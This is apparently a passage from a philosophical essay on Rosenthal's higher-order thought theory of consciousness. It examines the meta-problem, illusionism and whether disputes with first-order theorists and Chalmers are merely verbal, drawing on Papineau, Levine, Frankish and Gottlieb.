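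Papineau agrees that claims about experience cannot be derived from physical claims by reasoning alone. He calls this the derivability gap, and he thinks it has no bearing on whether experience is physical. But unlike Carruthers, he doubts that it explains why people find consciousness puzzling. Many other facts also seem hard to derive from physics, and few people find them puzzling. Philosophers disagree about whether experience is a special case, so it would be odd if ordinary people were responding to whatever makes it special.

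Papineau thinks that people are puzzled because they already take the mind to be distinct from the brain. In his view, the usual question of how brain processes "give rise to" experience assumes this. Fire gives rise to smoke, which is a separate thing, but the books on Papineau's shelves do not give rise to his library, because they are his library. He reports that Levine, who attributed the puzzle to the derivability gap in 1983, came to agree in *Purple Haze* that intuitive dualism causes it.

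This fits Rosenthal's view that critics who ask how a HOT produces experience are looking for a process that doesn't exist. But a critic can ask, without assuming that there are two things, why having one sort of thought should *be* having an experience when having almost any other sort isn't. Papineau's diagnosis does not apply to this version, which only compares one sort of thought with another.

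### Why people think there is a hard problem

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers discusses the problem of explaining why people think consciousness is hard to explain. People say, for instance, that they can't see how consciousness could be physical, that Mary learns something when she leaves her room, or that a physical duplicate of a person might feel nothing. Chalmers calls such statements "problem reports". Since making them is a kind of behaviour, explaining them is strictly speaking an easy problem.

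The twin also makes problem reports if she reflects on her thoughts as Ana does. She might say that no account of her HOTs could capture how orange looks to her, although by the critic's description orange does not look any way to her. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* describes how this could happen. It traces the hard problem to a method the brain uses to process sensory input, and argues that agents using this method would be puzzled about experience even in a purely physical world.

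If such an explanation also works for people, it threatens to debunk their intuitions, because they would report a gap whether or not there was one. Their reports would then be poor evidence for one. Chalmers takes this argument seriously and says that if he were a materialist, he would be an illusionist. But he thinks experience is real and that explaining people's judgments about it is not enough to explain it.

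Rosenthal replied to Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2019. His theory already partly answers the meta-problem, since it holds that people do not notice their higher-order thoughts (HOTs) and that a HOT may leave out much of what they could say about a quality. The theory also meets fairly well Chalmers's further requirement that an account of consciousness should fit with an account of what people say about it. On Rosenthal's view, when Ana reports that she is seeing orange, she expresses the thought that makes her seeing conscious.

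But "I am seeing orange" is an ordinary report. Chalmers distinguishes such reports from problem reports, and someone could make the ordinary ones all her life without finding anything puzzling about them. Experimental evidence makes this gap in Rosenthal's answer more serious. In 2018 Chalmers knew of no experiments on whether ordinary people find zombies conceivable, though he expected many people to share the central intuitions. The four studies in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* found that problem intuitions are not widespread.

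That result fits Rosenthal's suspicion that philosophers' intuitions come from their theories, but it also creates a problem for him. If everyone's HOTs go unnoticed but few people are puzzled, unnoticed HOTs cannot fully explain the puzzlement. The result is also a problem for Papineau, who thinks nearly everybody is an intuitive dualist. It matters less to critics, because whether the twin is coherent does not depend on how many people have thought about her.

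In *On the Meta-Problem*, Levine (2019) thinks that understanding acquaintance is the key both to consciousness and to why people find it problematic. On this view, people report a gap because they are in touch with something that physical theories leave out. He admits that it is a mystery how acquaintance with the contents of experience could give people data for a theory. A similar worry applies to Chalmers, because the twin's reports match Ana's even though the twin has no experience to base them on.

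Sękowski and Rorot (2021) describe the meta-problem as an attempt to end a deadlock by finding a question that both camps could formulate in the same way. In *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, White (2021) doubts that answering it will help. He argues that each of the main positions can account for problem reports and that we cannot tell which account is correct. So far, the present dispute supports his view. Rosenthal attributes the reports to the limits of our awareness of our own minds and Levine attributes them to acquaintance, but neither has proposed an observation that would favour one explanation over the other.

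### Whether this is illusionism

Illusionists such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett think that felt qualities only seem to exist. Clark, in *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns*, sums up their view by comparing the felt quality of a searing pain to a unicorn, something people have beliefs about but that does not exist. Rosenthal says that an experience is how one's mind appears to one, and that this appearance can occur without the state it represents, which raises the question of whether he is an illusionist too.

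In ordinary cases he isn't. When Ana sees sample 5, her visual state really has q5, which she uses to tell the sample from its neighbours, and Rosenthal agrees that there is something it is like for her to see it. The resemblance is closer when her HOT is empty. She then only represents the green she seems to see, as someone might represent a unicorn, but Rosenthal still says that she has an experience.

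Clark argues against illusionism that people cannot have conscious thoughts without a medium. Someone thinking about unicorns may silently hear the word or picture the animal, and sounds and colours are qualities. If an apparent quality is just another judgment, he asks, what medium carries that judgment? The objection does not apply easily to Rosenthal's theory, because its higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious. They need a physical basis in the brain, but not a medium that the person experiences.

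Papineau would put Rosenthal with the many materialists who think that consciousness exists and that people have false beliefs about it. Chalmers calls this view weak illusionism and says it fails to address the hard problem, because that problem does not depend on believing that experience is intrinsic or non-physical. Papineau replies that Chalmers has to choose between treating the hard problem as people's dualist intuitions and treating it as only the derivability gap. In the first case, materialists can answer the problem by rejecting those intuitions. In the second, they can accept the gap and deny that it counts against materialism.

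Papineau's reply works well as a defence of materialism. It helps Rosenthal less, because the charge is that he has not explained experience, and that could be true even if materialism is too. Someone who learns that her experience is not as simple as it seemed has corrected a mistake, but she may still wonder why she has an experience when her twin, by the critic's description, has none.

In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) asks people who stop short of his position what could justify their continued confidence that consciousness exists once we have explained all our intuitions about it. He thinks the answer would require either substance dualism or some mysterious intrinsic subjectivity. Rosenthal has an answer that assumes less. He uses "experience" to mean people's awareness of their own mental states, and explaining why that awareness makes experience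 seem mysterious is no reason to doubt that the awareness occurs.

Rosenthal and Weisberg suspect that their disagreement with illusionists is largely verbal. The two sides could agree about everything that happens in Ana's brain and about why it seems to her that something more is going on. Rosenthal would say that this explains her experience, whereas Frankish would say that it explains why she wrongly believes in felt qualities. They could still argue about which use of "experience" is closer to ordinary usage or more helpful in research, but they would not be disagreeing about any fact about Ana.

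### Whether the parties mean different things

Gottlieb, in *Verbal Disputes in the Theory of Consciousness*, argued that even the dispute between first-order and higher-order theorists is verbal. They appear to disagree about whether a mental state can be like something for a person who is not aware of it. Gottlieb thought that the two camps understood "like something" differently, and that they would agree if each spelled out what it meant. He relied on two sentences:

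1. A mental state *seems* some way to its subject only if she is in some way aware of it.
2. A mental state is such that its subject *feels* some way in virtue of being in it only if she is in some way aware of it.

Gottlieb took higher-order theorists to mean the first sentence and first-order theorists to mean the second. He claimed that both camps accept the first and reject the second. If so, they would have nothing left to disagree about.

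Farrell (2020), in *Commentary on Gottlieb’s ‘Verbal Disputes …’*, finds it plausible that the two camps understand the phrase differently but doubts that this makes their dispute verbal. Gottlieb, in *Reply to Commentators*, now agrees that his conclusion was wrong. He traces the main mistake to the second sentence, which he had assumed Rosenthal must reject. Rosenthal once allowed that unconscious perceptions have "thin phenomenality", which seemed to imply that people feel some way when they have them.

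Gottlieb changed his mind after comparing Rosenthal's theory with Michael Tye's first-order theory. Tye identifies the felt character of seeing a green apple with the properties that the experience represents, such as being green and being round. People can represent these properties unconsciously and feel nothing, so to be an experience, the state must also be poised to affect beliefs and desires. The represented properties determine which experience it is, and being poised determines whether it is an experience at all. Gottlieb now thinks that Rosenthal's theory has the same structure, with a state's place in the quality space determining which experience it is and a HOT determining whether it is one, though he notes that empty HOTs complicate this. Rosenthal can therefore accept the second sentence, which first-order theorists reject, and the two camps disagree about what it takes for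 someone to feel something.

A similar comparison suggests that Rosenthal's dispute with Chalmers is not verbal either. Suppose Chalmers agreed to use "experience" only for awareness of one's own states, as Rosenthal describes it. He would have to say that the twin has experiences, since she has all of Ana's HOTs. But he would still think that she lacks something Ana has, and he would need another word for it. Rosenthal would deny that the new word named anything.
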